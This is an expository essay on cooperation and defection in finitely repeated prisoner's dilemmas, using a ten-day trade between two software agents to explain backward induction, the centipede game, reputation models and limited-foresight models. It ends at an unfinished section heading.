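# Cooperation between AI agents when defection at a known future date is foreseeable

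## Repeated dealings with a known last round

When two parties deal with each other repeatedly, each has a reason to cooperate that it would lack in a single meeting, because the other can respond to cheating today by refusing to cooperate tomorrow. On the last day that reason disappears. If both parties know in advance which day is the last, cooperation can fail on earlier days too, because a party that expects its partner to cheat at the end anyway has no future cooperation to lose by cheating the day before. Game theorists have studied this problem since the early 1950s, mostly through the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. They use its repeated version to model arms spending by rival states and price setting by two firms that share a market. AI agents that trade or work with other AI agents can face the same problem, and their instructions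 may state the end date.

### A ten-day trade

Suppose two software agents, A and B, have a ten-day contract to trade services. Each day A owes B a batch of translated documents, and B owes A a batch of cleaned data. Both send their batches at noon, so neither can inspect the other's batch before sending its own. Either agent could send junk instead and use the computing time it saves for something else. Both know the contract ends on day ten, after which they will never deal with each other again.

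To cooperate here is to send real work, and to defect is to send junk. The table gives the day's payoffs, A's first.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

An agent gets T (the temptation, 5) for defecting alone, R (the reward, 3) for mutual cooperation, P (the punishment, 1) for mutual defection, and S (the "sucker" payoff, 0) for cooperating alone. Any game with T > R > P > S is a prisoner's dilemma. Writers on the repeated game usually also require R to be at least the average of T and S. That holds here, since 3 is more than 2.5, so the agents earn more by cooperating every round than by taking turns defecting.

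Suppose the contract lasted a single day. If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. So A does better by defecting whatever B does, and the same goes for B. They end up with 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices where neither agent can gain by changing its own choice alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out that in the one-day case, each agent needs to know only its own payoffs to conclude that it should defect.

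Each of the ten days is a round, and the agents can base their actions on the history, which is the record of what both did in all earlier rounds. A strategy is a plan that names an action for every possible history, including histories that never occur. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *Discounted Repeated Games*, give the example of a history in which both players cooperate, then the second defects alone, then both defect. A strategy has to specify what its owner does in round four after that history. There are 64 possible histories before round four and 262,144 before round ten, so people who study the game mostly discuss short rules that cover all of them.

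The two most important such rules are tit for tat and grim trigger. An agent that plays tit for tat cooperates in the first round, then copies its partner's previous move. This rule scored highest in the political scientist Robert Axelrod's first tournament of game-playing programs. An agent that plays grim trigger cooperates until either side defects, then defects in every later round.

### If the contract had no end date

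Cooperation is most likely when no round is certain to be the last. Suppose each day is followed by another with continuation probability p, and B plays grim trigger. What should A do?

If A cooperates throughout, it expects 3 today, 3 tomorrow if there is a tomorrow, and so on:

3 + 3p + 3p² + … = 3/(1 − p)

If A defects today it gets 5, and then B defects for good. A's best reply to that is to defect too, which brings 1 on each later day:

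5 + p + p² + … = 5 + p/(1 − p)

Cooperating is at least as good when R/(1 − p) ≥ T + pP/(1 − p). Multiply both sides by (1 − p) and rearrange, and the condition becomes

p ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2

When p is 0.9, A expects 30 points from cooperating and 14 from defecting. At 0.5 both are worth 6, and at 0.4 defecting is worth more, 5.67 to 5. With these payoffs the threshold is 0.5, because defecting gains A 2 points once and loses it 2 points on every later day that occurs, and the expected number of later days is exactly one when p is 0.5.

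The threshold moves with the payoffs. Magazinnik, in *Lecture 5*, of a game theory course at MIT, runs the same derivation for two trading powers that get 10 each from free trade, 4 each from a trade war, and 12 and 1 when only one of them protects its market. There the threshold is only one quarter, since a trade war costs 6 a period against a one-time gain of 2. (Magazinnik works with a discount factor, the value today of a point received tomorrow, in place of a continuation probability. The algebra is the same.)

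Grim trigger is the harshest of the usual rules, and milder rules need a longer expected future to sustain cooperation. Against tit for tat, A could defect one day and cooperate the next, collecting 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. To make that unprofitable, p must be at least (T − R)/(R − S), which is two thirds with the payoffs here.

Whether grim trigger's threat is credible depends on how the strategy is stated. In Magazinnik's version, a player reacts only to the other side's defections. If A slips and defects once, A cooperates again the next day, and B, who is supposed to punish forever, would do better to overlook the slip whenever p is above one half. B's threat is then not credible, and the pair of strategies is an equilibrium after every history only if p is exactly one half. In the version that Jackson and colleagues use, both players defect forever once either has deviated. After a slip,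 each expects the other to defect, so defecting is the best reply and both would carry out the threat.

This repairs a property called subgame perfection. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, no player can gain by departing from their strategy at any point in the game, including points that play never reaches. Two-sided grim trigger has this property whenever p is at least one half.

The condition on p shows only that an open future makes steady cooperation possible between self-interested agents, not that they will cooperate. Two agents that always defect are also in equilibrium, however long the future. By the folk theorem, if players are sufficiently patient, mutual cooperation can take up any fraction of the rounds, from none to all, in some equilibrium. Axelrod (2000) attributes the possibility of cooperation to the players not knowing when the game will end, and calls the weight of later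 rounds in a current choice the "shadow of the future".

### With day ten fixed

When the last round is known, backward induction can solve the game by working from the last move to the first, assuming that every later move will be the best one available.

Day ten is the last, so the two agents face the payoff table as it stands, and both defect whatever they did before. On day nine, both therefore know they will each get 1 point on day ten whatever they do now, which adds 1 to every entry in the table. If B cooperates, A gets 6 points by defecting and 4 by cooperating; if B defects, A gets 2 by defecting and 1 by cooperating. A therefore defects, and so does B. On day eight, the two days that follow are worth a fixed 2 points, so both defect again. The table below continues this reasoning back to day one.

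| Day | Points already fixed for later days | If partner cooperates: defect / cooperate | If partner defects: defect / cooperate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0 | 5 / 3 | 1 / 0 |
| 9 | 1 | 6 / 4 | 2 / 1 |
| 8 | 2 | 7 / 5 | 3 / 2 |
| 7 | 3 | 8 / 6 | 4 / 3 |
| 6 | 4 | 9 / 7 | 5 / 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 / 8 | 6 / 5 |
| 4 | 6 | 11 / 9 | 7 / 6 |
| 3 | 7 | 12 / 10 | 8 / 7 |
| 2 | 8 | 13 / 11 | 9 / 8 |
| 1 | 9 | 14 / 12 | 10 / 9 |

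On every day, defecting earns an agent 2 points more than cooperating if the other agent cooperates and 1 point more if the other defects, because the later days add the same amount whichever it chooses. Both agents therefore defect from the first day and finish with 10 points each, where ten days of cooperation would have given them 30 each. Game theorists call this spread of defection from the last round to earlier ones unraveling.

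A longer contract doesn't help. The same argument holds for the hundred rounds in LessWrong's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, and the loss is bigger, with each player getting 100 points instead of the 300 they would get by cooperating in every round.

In the prisoner's dilemma, this result does not depend on requiring subgame perfection, which is a strict standard. Magazinnik writes out the trade game played twice, with eight strategies for each side, and only one of the 64 pairings is even an ordinary Nash equilibrium. In that pairing, both sides protect their markets throughout. The stricter standard also rules out odd plans such as "always defect, but start cooperating if I have ever cooperated twice". Against a constant defector, that plan produces the same ten days of junk as constant defection, because its condition for cooperating is never met.

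The same reasoning can undermine threats as well as cooperation. In the economist Reinhard Selten's chain-store paradox, which the textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* works through, a chain with stores in twenty markets faces a new competitor in each market in turn. Fighting a competitor is expensive, but it might deter later ones. In the twentieth market there are no later ones, so the chain gives way and shares the market. Everyone can foresee this, so fighting in the nineteenth market would deter nobody, and the chain gives way there too. The same argument applies to each earlier market, so a reputation for fighting has no value and the chain never fights.

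### What the argument takes for granted

Backward induction is valid, but only if both agents know which round is last, it is common knowledge that both are rational, and the stage game (the game they repeat) has a single equilibrium.

The last round must be common knowledge, meaning that each agent knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on. The argument doesn't need an exact end date, however, only a latest possible one. If both agents know that the contract can't run past day ten, then on day ten they know there is no day eleven, and the induction starts from there. The Stanford entry traces this observation to the philosopher Gregory Kavka and illustrates it with a shopkeeper who makes at most one sale a second and will live less than a thousand years. He and any customer can work out that they will do business fewer than a trillion times, so apparently they should cheat each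 other today, a conclusion few people would accept. According to the entry, the usual models assume the two know far too much, since each would have to know the exact chance of another sale at every future moment and know that the other knows it. Two software agents with a dated contract come much closer to meeting this requirement, at least on this point.

The argument requires each agent to pick the action with the higher payoff and to know that the other is rational in this sense too. On day ten, A can see from the payoff table that it should defect. On day nine, A must also know that B is rational to be sure that today's choice can't influence tomorrow's. On day eight, A has to predict what B will do on day nine, so A must also know that B knows that A is rational. Each earlier day adds another layer, which makes nine by day one. A must also keep believing all this despite contrary evidence.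 Even after B has cooperated for nine days, A is supposed to be certain that B will defect on the tenth. Many philosophers and economists think the argument fails at this point. Under logical decision theory, in which an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its own decision procedure, the conclusion fails for different reasons.

The need for a single equilibrium is the least obvious of the three. The last round of the prisoner's dilemma has only one equilibrium, so neither player can use that round as a reward or a threat. Magazinnik gives an example with two equilibria, in which two players choose from three moves each and play twice. One combination of moves gives each player 8, but it is not an equilibrium of a single play because either player can get 9 by deviating. Two other combinations are equilibria, one giving each player 5 and the other giving each 3. The players can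 agree to aim for 8 each in the first round, then play the equilibrium that gives 5 if both kept to the agreement and the one that gives 3 if either did not. Keeping to the plan gives a player 8 + 5 = 13, while deviating in the first round gives 9 + 3 = 12. The players can therefore sustain cooperation in the first round even though both know exactly when the game ends. The threat is believable because the worse outcome is also an equilibrium, so neither player could gain by deviating from it alone in the second round.

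For A and B, this would require a last day with two possible outcomes, one good for both and one bad for both. In either outcome, neither agent could gain by changing only its own action. A final handover that works only if both agents turn up might be enough.

### Taking turns: the centipede game

The centipede game shows that the same problem arises when A and B take turns instead of acting at the same moment. In the Stanford entry's version, one of many, they start with a stack of five one-dollar bills. At each turn, the mover takes either one bill or two. If the mover takes two, the game ends, both players keep what they have collected, and nobody gets the rest.

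| Decision | Who moves | Final payoffs (A, B) if the mover takes two |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | A | 2, 0 |
| Second | B | 1, 2 |
| Third | A | 3, 1 |
| Fourth | B | 2, 3 |

If B takes a single bill at the fourth decision, A takes the last one, and they finish with three bills for A and two for B.

Start again from the end. At the fourth decision B chooses between 3 dollars and 2, and takes two bills. At the third, A can have 3 dollars now or end up with 2 after B's move, so A takes two bills. At the second, B compares 2 dollars with 1. At the first, A compares 2 dollars with 1 and takes two bills immediately. A leaves with 2 dollars, B with nothing, and three dollars stay on the table, although both would have been richer if they had gone on taking one bill at a time to the end. (People who play the game for money seldom stop it at the first move.)

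The centipede game is closely related to the ten-day trade. The entry derives it from a prisoner's dilemma in which the players move in turn, P is zero and nobody ever forgives a defection, so grim trigger is in effect part of the rules. Cooperation unravels even though each player sees everything the other has done before choosing. Two agents that hand over a large job in instalments, each waiting for the other's piece before sending the next, are in a similar position and have a strong reason to keep the last instalment small.

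### Where foreseeable defection comes from

In all these examples, the agents foresee defection because they know when the last round will be. An agent may also foresee it from what it knows about its partner, or because it expects a change in the payoffs or in the balance of power between them. The distinction matters because a measure that removes one cause may not affect another.

The induction depends on expecting defection on a known last day, so the natural remedies remove either the known date or the expectation of defection. The designers of a market can make the closing date random, so that no round is certain to be the last. They can let other traders see how A behaved on day ten, so that A has something to lose with somebody else on day eleven, which the chain store did not. They can also deter or prevent defection on the last day itself, by holding a deposit that a defector forfeits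 or by having both agents commit beforehand to software that neither can alter.

A partner's code or record can also make defection foreseeable. Suppose A has read B's code and found a line that makes B defect from day seven on, or B has done so in each of its last five contracts. B need not be rational or have reasoned about the end of the contract, so a random closing date will not change its behaviour. In this case, a public record is useful mainly as a warning, because it lets A pick another partner or demand a deposit first. Staged exchange limits how much A can lose on the day B defects, and a sanction, meaning any action that lowers a defector's payoff, may deter B if B's behaviour responds to payoffs. If A is stuck with B, it has to decide how long to go on cooperating.

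The third possibility is that the game is about to change. Suppose A and B have an open-ended contract with a continuation probability of 0.6, above the threshold of one half. Then A learns that a second supplier will open next week, which will make a breakdown with B less harmful and raise A's payoff from mutual defection from 1 to 2. A's threshold rises to (5 − 3)/(5 − 2), or two thirds, which is higher than 0.6. The continuation probability hasn't changed, but B can now foresee that A will stop cooperating. If both know the date and expect only defection after it, neither has a reason to cooperate on the day before the supplier opens, just as neither had a reason to on day nine of the fixed contract.

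Cooperation can unravel similarly in a relationship that is gradually ending, even without a firm upper limit on the number of rounds. If the chance of another round falls low enough and stays low, two well-informed agents can calculate the day when the prospect of future rounds no longer justifies cooperating, and the backward induction starts from that day.

Changes in power are the hardest of these to guard against, because they can make the remedies for defection ineffective as well as end cooperation. An ally that expects to dominate after a joint victory may have little to fear from sanctions, or from a bad reputation among parties it no longer needs. Keeping the date of the change uncertain can protect dealings before the change but not after it. Protection afterward has to come from arrangements that both sides make while they still need each other and that the stronger side cannot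 later undo, such as a deposit with a third party that will still be able to hold on to it.

In practice the causes overlap, and an observer who sees only that B tends to defect on day nine of ten can't tell which one is responsible. The observer can find out by changing the length of the contract. If B cooperates through day nine of a twenty-day contract, B was responding to the approaching end, and a random closing date might prevent the defection. If B still defects on day nine, the closing date wasn't the cause.

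## When to stop cooperating with a partner who is expected to defect

Suppose A has read B's code and found that B cooperates as long as A does, never forgives a defection, and defects on day ten regardless. A should cooperate with B for most of the contract, even though it can be certain that B will defect. The backward induction argument for defecting on day one does not apply here, because it rests on the assumption that B also reasons by backward induction.

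### If A knows the date

| A's plan | Days 1–8 | Day 9 | Day 10 | A's total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defect from day one | 12 | 1 | 1 | 14 |
| Cooperate for eight days, then defect | 24 | 5 | 1 | 30 |
| Cooperate for nine days, then defect | 24 | 3 | 1 | 28 |
| Cooperate throughout | 24 | 3 | 0 | 27 |

If A never cooperates, it scores 16 points fewer than it would with its best plan. Even if A cooperates throughout and B defects on the last day, A scores almost twice as much as it would by never cooperating.

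A earns 3 points instead of 1 for each day it delays its own defection, so it should defect the day before B is expected to. *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) gives the general rule for partners that play a threshold strategy, which means they reciprocate until a chosen round and defect from then on. The best reply to a threshold of m is a threshold of m − 1. Cooperation is therefore worth starting for A if B is expected to defect on day three or later.

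If A is wrong about when B will defect, A can lose more by defecting too early than too late. Suppose A expects B to defect on day six and so defects on day five, when B would have waited until day ten. A gets 22 points and could have had 30. If A instead plans to defect on day nine and B defects on day six, A gets 19 points and could have had 22. A loses 2 points for every day of cooperation it gives up by moving too early, but at most 3 points in total by moving too late, because it stops cooperating once B has defected. Embrey and colleagues point out that a conditional cooperator can receive the sucker payoff in at most one round, however long the game is.

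### If A has only a probability

Usually A won't know the date. Let h be the chance that B defects today, and let G be how much more A gets on later days if cooperation survives today than it would get from mutual defection on those days. The points A would get from mutual defection on later days are the same in every case, so they don't affect the comparison.

| | B cooperates today (chance 1 − h) | B defects today (chance h) |
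| --- | --- | --- |
| A cooperates | R + G | S |
| A defects | T | P |

Only the top left cell contains G, since B never forgives. Cooperating is at least as good for A when

(1 − h)(R + G) + hS ≥ (1 − h)T + hP

Collecting the terms with 1 − h on the left and those with h on the right gives

(1 − h)(G − (T − R)) ≥ h(P − S)

The left side is what A gains by holding back when B cooperates, and the right side is what A loses by sending real work when B sends junk. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, if G is at least 2, A should cooperate as long as h is at most (G − 2)/(G − 1). If G is less than 2, A should defect.

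If B is sure to cooperate on day ten after cooperating on day nine, A can defect on day ten and get 5 points instead of 1, so G is 4. A should then send real work on day nine as long as h, the chance that B sends junk that day, is below two thirds. If B has an even chance of defecting on day ten, A expects only 3 points from that day, so G is 2. A is then indifferent on day nine if h is zero and should defect if h is any higher. If B is certain to defect on day ten, G is zero and A should defect on day nine, as in the case of a known date.

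G is largest at the start. If a B that cooperates on day one will keep reciprocating until day ten, then G on day one is 18, and A should cooperate unless the chance of immediate defection exceeds 16 in 17. Embrey and colleagues use a statistic that gives the same threshold here. It is the probability above which a player must believe its partner plays grim trigger, rather than always defecting, for grim trigger to be the better choice. For this ten-day contract, that probability is 1 in 17.

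The best day for A to defect depends on both how likely B is to defect and when. If B's chance of defecting is the same every day, A should cooperate through day nine if that chance is below about 36% and defect on day one if it is higher. If B's defection date is equally likely to be day eight, nine or ten, A should defect on day eight, which earns an average of 26.7 points, compared with 26.3 for day nine and 26 for day seven.

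The rule also depends on B never forgiving. If B would return to cooperation after a day or two of retaliation, A loses less by defecting and has less reason to keep cooperating.

An estimate of h can come from B's past contracts or, if there are none, from how similar agents usually behave. Backhaus and Breitmoser's *Inequity Aversion and Limited Foresight in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* reanalysed twelve experiments on people and found defectors, cautious cooperators and strong cooperators in all of them. Each type's strategy barely changed between experiments, but the share of each type depended strongly on the terms of the game. B's good conduct so far is weaker evidence than it looks, because B may have cooperated only for the sake of future rounds. The experiment in *Revisiting strategic versus non-strategic cooperation* separated people who cooperate for this strategic reason from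 those who would cooperate anyway, by telling players whether the current round was the last. According to Embrey and colleagues, it found mostly strategic cooperation, which gives little reason to expect cooperation on the last day.

### If both agents reason this way

So far B has followed a fixed plan. If B can also predict A, B will see that A means to defect on day nine and will defect on day eight instead. A can foresee that too and defect on day seven. Each time an agent moves its defection earlier in this way, it gains 3 points and the other agent loses 7.

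| First defection | By | A's total | B's total | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Day 9 | A | 30 | 25 | 55 |
| Day 8 | B | 23 | 28 | 51 |
| Day 7 | A | 26 | 21 | 47 |
| Day 1 | Both | 10 | 10 | 20 |

If neither agent can stop predicting the other, the result is the same as under backward induction. If one of them does stop, the outcome depends on which agent looks further ahead. Suppose B looks one step ahead: it assumes that A will defect on day ten and plans to defect on day nine. A looks two steps ahead, predicts this, and defects on day eight. A gets 28 and B gets 23. If A had waited until day ten, it would have got only 25. But if neither had looked ahead and both had defected on day ten, each would have got 28, so A's extra foresight only prevented the loss that B's looking ahead would have caused it.

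A can also overestimate B's foresight. If B plans to defect on day nine but A expects a much cleverer opponent and defects on day four, A gets 20 points when it could have had 28.

People learn to defect earlier only slowly. Embrey and colleagues had students play 20 or 30 short games in a row, each against a randomly chosen partner. In the version most favourable to cooperation, each game lasted eight rounds, and T was 5 and S about −1.8 on a scale where R is 3 and P is 1. Among pairs in which neither player defected in the first round, the most common round of first defection came about one round earlier for every ten games played. According to a learning model fitted to the students' choices, the most profitable plan was to defect from round seven or eight in the first game, and from round five or six by the end of the session. Defecting in every round from the start would have earned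 less. But in another eight-round version, with T at 8 and S at about −4.7 on the same scale, constant defection was the most profitable plan from the first game.

### Heller's model of limited foresight

*Three steps ahead* (Heller, 2015) presents a model in which cooperation can survive even if it pays to look one step further ahead than one's partner. Such an advantage would be expected to make agents look further and further ahead until cooperation disappears. In the model, a large population plays repeated prisoner's dilemmas in pairs, and the length of each game is random and usually long. Agents differ in how early they learn that the game is ending. An agent with level-one foresight learns this only in the last round, while an agent with level-three foresight learns it when three rounds are left, counting the current one. Each agent also has a chance p of learning its partner's level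 before they start, for example from the partner's past behaviour. Types of agent that earn more become more common.

In the model, defecting earns one point more than cooperating, whatever the partner does. The example below uses payoffs of 5, 4, 1 and 0 because, if foresight doesn't reduce an agent's payoff, the result holds only when mutual cooperation earns more than 3 points.

Heller finds a stable population that contains only level-one and level-three agents. Everyone reciprocates until they learn when the game will end. Level-one agents then defect in the last round. Level-three agents defect in the last two rounds, or in the last three if they have seen that their partner is also level three. The two types' earnings therefore differ only in the third-last and second-last rounds. The table gives those earnings for p = 1/2, with level two added for comparison.

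| | Against level one | Against level three |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Level one | 8 | 4 |
| Level two | 9 | 3 |
| Level three | 9 | 3.5 |

A level-three agent, with its longer foresight, earns one point more than a level-one agent against a level-one partner, but less against a level-three partner. A level-three agent waits an extra round before defecting if it recognises that its partner is level one, whereas two level-three agents that recognise each other both defect sooner. Each type does better when it is rare, so the population settles at one third level one and two thirds level three, where both earn the same. Level-two agents can't spread in this population because level-three partners don't wait for them and they learn of the end too late to defect with three rounds left.

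Level four has no advantage either, provided p isn't too high. An agent that recognises a level-three partner could gain one point by defecting with four rounds left. But with probability 1 − p the partner hasn't recognised the agent and would cooperate for another round, so the agent would gain 4 points by waiting. Waiting is better if 4(1 − p) is more than 1, which means p must be below three quarters. Above that, agents respond to each other by defecting earlier and earlier. If p is below four ninths, partners notice short foresight too rarely for it to be an advantage, and the mixed population isn't stable.

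Constant defection is also stable in this model, and the mixture of levels one and three is the sole stable outcome only if R is above 3 and agents start by cooperating with any partner that has not defected. Heller also notes that the result carries over to games of fixed length only if agents cannot count the remaining rounds. A software agent with a dated contract can easily count them. The model fits better where agents have to notice that an arrangement is ending. Heller (2013), an earlier version of *Three Steps Ahead*, suggests interpreting foresight as the effort spent looking for signs of the end. It also treats short foresight as a commitment an agent might make voluntarily. An agent that could prove it had never looked up the end date would have made such a commitment.

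### Announcing a date, or cooperating to the end

Whether A should tell B when it plans to stop depends on what B does with the information. The table covers the case where B believes A and picks its own best reply.

| What B knows about A | B's best reply | A's total | B's total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A will defect from day nine | Defect from day eight | 23 | 28 |
| A will defect from day ten | Defect from day nine | 25 | 30 |
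| A will never defect first | Defect on day ten | 27 | 32 |

The later B believes the date to be, the more A earns, even though B always defects first, so A earns less if it honestly announces an early date. If B planned to defect on day ten and A on day nine, A would get 30 by saying nothing and 23 by telling B. A still has a reason to tell B, which could then find another supplier and wouldn't send real work in return for junk. A also loses nothing by announcing the date if B's plan is fixed in code and can't respond.

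The table also shows why B should doubt what it hears. A does best if B believes that A will never defect first, because A can then defect on day nine and get 30. In a variant of the model, Heller lets agents send false signals about their foresight without effort, and the only equilibrium outcome is defection in every round. If there were a last stage at which anyone still cooperated, an agent could imitate the others up to that stage and then defect just before they do, so no such stage can exist in equilibrium. Cooperation can survive if deceiving a partner and detecting deception both take effort. Level-three agents then make an effort to pass as level one, and sometimes fail. So an announcement helps A only if B can check it, perhaps by reading A's code.

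If B can check, A does best in the table by never defecting first. Two agents that both follow this rule get 30 points each. Against a partner that is certain to defect on day ten, A scores 3 points less by following the rule than by secretly defecting on day nine. But if A has misjudged B, and B would have cooperated to the end, defecting on day nine gives A the same 30 points as cooperating throughout and cuts B's total from 30 to 25.

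Many people cooperate to the end. *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Mao, Dworkin and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in which 94 people each played up to 400 ten-round games over twenty weekdays, with randomly assigned partners. (Subtracting 2 from each payoff gives the game used here, with S at −1.) Players defected in earlier and earlier rounds for about a week, and then the shift stopped. From day seven on, 36 of the 94 waited for their partner to defect first in at least 80% of their games. These 36 earned less than the other players every day from the second day on. When asked why they cooperated, some cited fairness or the other player's welfare, while others thought it was in their own long-run interest.

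The other players benefited too. Mao and colleagues simulated a population of learning agents and found that without such cooperators, defection spread back to the first round. When cooperators made up 40% of the population, the other agents mostly settled on defecting from round nine. Halting the spread required a share of at least about 10%.

A minority can have this effect in the ten-day trade. Suppose one trader in five never defects first and the rest defect from day five. A newcomer that defects on day four, just before the majority, gets 20 points for certain. If it waits until day ten, it gets 32 from the cooperators and 17 from everyone else, which also averages 20. If the majority moved to day four, waiting would be the better plan, so traders have no reason to keep defecting earlier. This is some support for cooperating on principle, though the benefit goes mostly to others. The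 participants could also have guessed that they would meet the same people again, which may have encouraged them to cooperate.

### Shrinking the last days, or leaving

A can also change the terms instead of deciding when to defect. The obvious step is to make the last day smaller so that B has less to take. But suppose A cuts day ten to a fifth of its size. If B was planning to exploit A on day ten, waiting for that day is now worth 0.8 points more than mutual defection, while defecting on day nine gains B 2 points immediately. B will therefore move to day nine. To avoid this, A has to taper the trade so that each day is at least half the size of the one before. (Splitting an exchange into small steps develops the same idea.)

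With the payoffs used here, tapering is rarely worth it. If days nine and ten shrink to a half and a quarter of their normal size and both agents would have cooperated anyway, each gives up 3.75 points, which is more than A risks by misjudging B's date. Tapering makes more sense when a single defection can do serious damage, because a defection at a quarter of the normal size does a quarter of the damage. If B's junk could corrupt A's systems and S were −20, then on day nine, with G at 4, A could accept at most a 9% chance of defection, down from 67%.

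Leaving is simpler if A has other work available. Against a B that will defect on day ten, A can cooperate through day nine and do the other work on day ten. This beats staying for mutual defection if the other work yields more than 1 point, and A never has to cheat anyone. Leaving a day earlier is harder to justify on payoffs alone. A could get 6 points over the last two days by staying and defecting first, so the other work would have to yield more than 3 points a day, which is more than A gets from cooperating with B.

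An early exit has the same weakness as an announced date. If B knows that A will be gone on day ten, B will defect on day nine, the last day, or earlier if it expects A to respond. A can avoid this by giving no notice, but then B has no time to find a replacement. And if B would have cooperated on day ten, A loses the difference between 3 points and whatever it earns elsewhere.

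## Why cooperation often lasts until near the end

Two agents that can each predict the other perfectly will defect from the first round. But people who play games of known length for money usually cooperate for most of the game and defect in the last few rounds. Economists have several explanations, and each drops one assumption of the backward induction argument: that each agent is sure its partner is rational, that each agent seeks the highest possible score, that each agent can count the rounds, or that the last round has only one equilibrium.

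### A small chance that the partner reciprocates

The best-known explanation relies on one player's doubt about the other. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982), player A assigns a small probability to player B being an agent that can only play tit for tat. This doubt gives a rational B a reason to act like a tit-for-tat player.

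Suppose A thinks there is an even chance that B is a reciprocator. To keep the last days simple, the reciprocator in this example never forgives. If B is rational and defects on day one, A learns that B is not a reciprocator, both defect from then on, and B gets 14 points. If B instead imitates a reciprocator for eight days and defects on day nine, it gets 30. A knows that B may be doing this and can compare its own plans.

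| A first defects on | If B is a reciprocator | If B is an imitator | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Day 8 | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| Day 9 | 30 | 26 | 28 |
| Day 10 | 32 | 25 | 28.5 |
| Never, unless B does | 30 | 25 | 27.5 |

A's best plan is to cooperate through day nine, and B's best reply to that is to defect on day nine. Neither can gain by changing its plan, so this is an equilibrium. Both agents score far more than the 10 points they would get under backward induction.

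A revises its estimate of B by Bayes' rule. If A's estimate is q, and a rational B would cooperate today with probability y, then after seeing B cooperate A's new estimate is

q / (q + (1 − q)y)

For the first eight days y is 1, because a rational B cooperates too, so A learns nothing from B's cooperation and its estimate stays at one half. On day nine y is 0, so if B sends real work that day, A can be certain that B is a reciprocator. If B defects on any day, A's estimate falls to zero and stays there. When y is between 0 and 1, the estimate rises gradually as B cooperates. For example, if q is 0.3 and y is 0.5, it rises to 0.46.

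An even chance is a lot of doubt, and A needs nearly that much in a ten-day contract. If A's estimate is below 3/7, it does better by defecting on day eight, and the simple equilibrium above fails. In a longer contract, much less doubt is enough. Kreps and colleagues prove this for tit for tat. To outline their proof, we count only points above the 1 a day that mutual defection brings, and let n be the number of days left, including today.

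1. Once both know that B is rational, and know that they both know it, backward induction applies and nobody earns anything extra. If B defects on a cooperating A, it therefore gets at most 4 extra points, all of them today.
2. A can always return to cooperation and continue until B next defects. Even if A itself has just defected, this brings it at least 2q(n − 1) − 2 extra points on average.
3. An agent playing tit for tat never finishes more than 5 points behind its partner. So B can secure at least 2q(n − 1) − 7 by imitating.
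4. If B cooperates today, it loses at most 1 point and then has n − 1 days left, which are worth at least 2q(n − 2) − 7. Cooperating is better than defecting if 2q(n − 2) − 8 is more than 4, which means that n is more than 2 + 6/q.

If q is 10%, a rational B reciprocates as long as more than 62 days remain, however long the contract is. A can work this out too, and since an isolated defection against tit for tat doesn't pay, A has little reason to defect early on. Kreps and colleagues conclude that the number of rounds in which either agent defects has an upper limit that depends on q but not on the length of the game. In the more efficient equilibria (those where no other equilibrium would make one agent better off without harming the other), both agents cooperate until at most 3 + 6/q rounds remain. If q is 10%, that is 63 days, whether the contract lasts a hundred days or ten thousand.

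According to the paper, these ceilings are loose. In one of its examples, A is certain that B plays tit for tat, so A should defect only on the last day, but the formula allows up to ten days of defection. In short games, the formula puts almost no limit on defection.

The argument works even if nobody is deceived. Suppose B is rational and A knows it, but B isn't sure that A knows. B will imitate tit for tat in the hope of fooling A, and A will act as if it were fooled because it profits from B's cooperation. Kreps and colleagues show that adding further layers of uncertainty about what the other player knows doesn't change the result. Cooperation until near the end can be rational as long as it isn't common knowledge that B is not a tit-for-tat player.

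The kind of doubt matters more than its size. Suppose A suspects only that B enjoys mutual cooperation, so that B would prefer it to exploiting A. If both know that A is selfish, A will defect on the last day, B will defect in response even if it does enjoy mutual cooperation, and cooperation unravels as before. If each suspects this of the other, one equilibrium has cooperation until the last few days, but others have none. A committed reciprocator is more useful to A than a well-meaning partner, because the reciprocator cooperates on the last day regardless of what it expects A to do that day.

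The theory doesn't explain where the reciprocators come from. *Rational actors, tit-for-tat types, and the evolution of cooperation* (Guttman) derives them from an evolutionary model that also contains rational agents, so the doubt that Kreps and colleagues assume becomes a result of the model. However, exploiters eventually drove out cooperation in the simulations in *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma* (Nachbar, 1989), though partial cooperation could last a long time first. Nachbar also argues that cooperation did well in Axelrod's simulation because restrictions on the available strategies left that game with no equilibrium of pure defection.

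### Settling for almost the best payoff

In *Collusive Behavior in Noncooperative Epsilon-Equilibria of Oligopolies with Long but Finite Lives* (1980), the economist Roy Radner instead let players settle for slightly less than the best payoff. In an epsilon-equilibrium, no player can gain more than a small amount, epsilon, by changing its plan.

If A and B both reciprocate to the end, each gets 30 points. A's best deviation is to defect on day ten, which gets it 32. The 2-point gain averages 0.2 a day over ten days and 0.02 a day over a hundred. Two agents that ignore gains of 0.2 a day or less can therefore cooperate throughout a ten-day contract, and the threshold is even lower for longer contracts.

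People usually defect near the end, and a small change to the example produces the same pattern. Suppose each agent reconsiders its plan every morning, averages the possible gain over the remaining days, and ignores anything up to 0.5 points a day. On day seven, with four days left, a gain of 2 points averages exactly 0.5 a day, so the agents can still cooperate. With three days left, it averages 0.67 a day, so they can't. They therefore cooperate for seven days and defect for three. In a hundred-day contract, they would cooperate for 97 days and again defect for three.

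This idea gives a weak reason for an agent to ignore the gain. On the last day an agent can gain 2 points without giving anything up, and a carefully written program would take them. The idea is more plausible for people, or for any agent that learns from its results, since noisy results may make a difference of 0.2 points a day take a long time to notice.

### Players who cannot count to the last round

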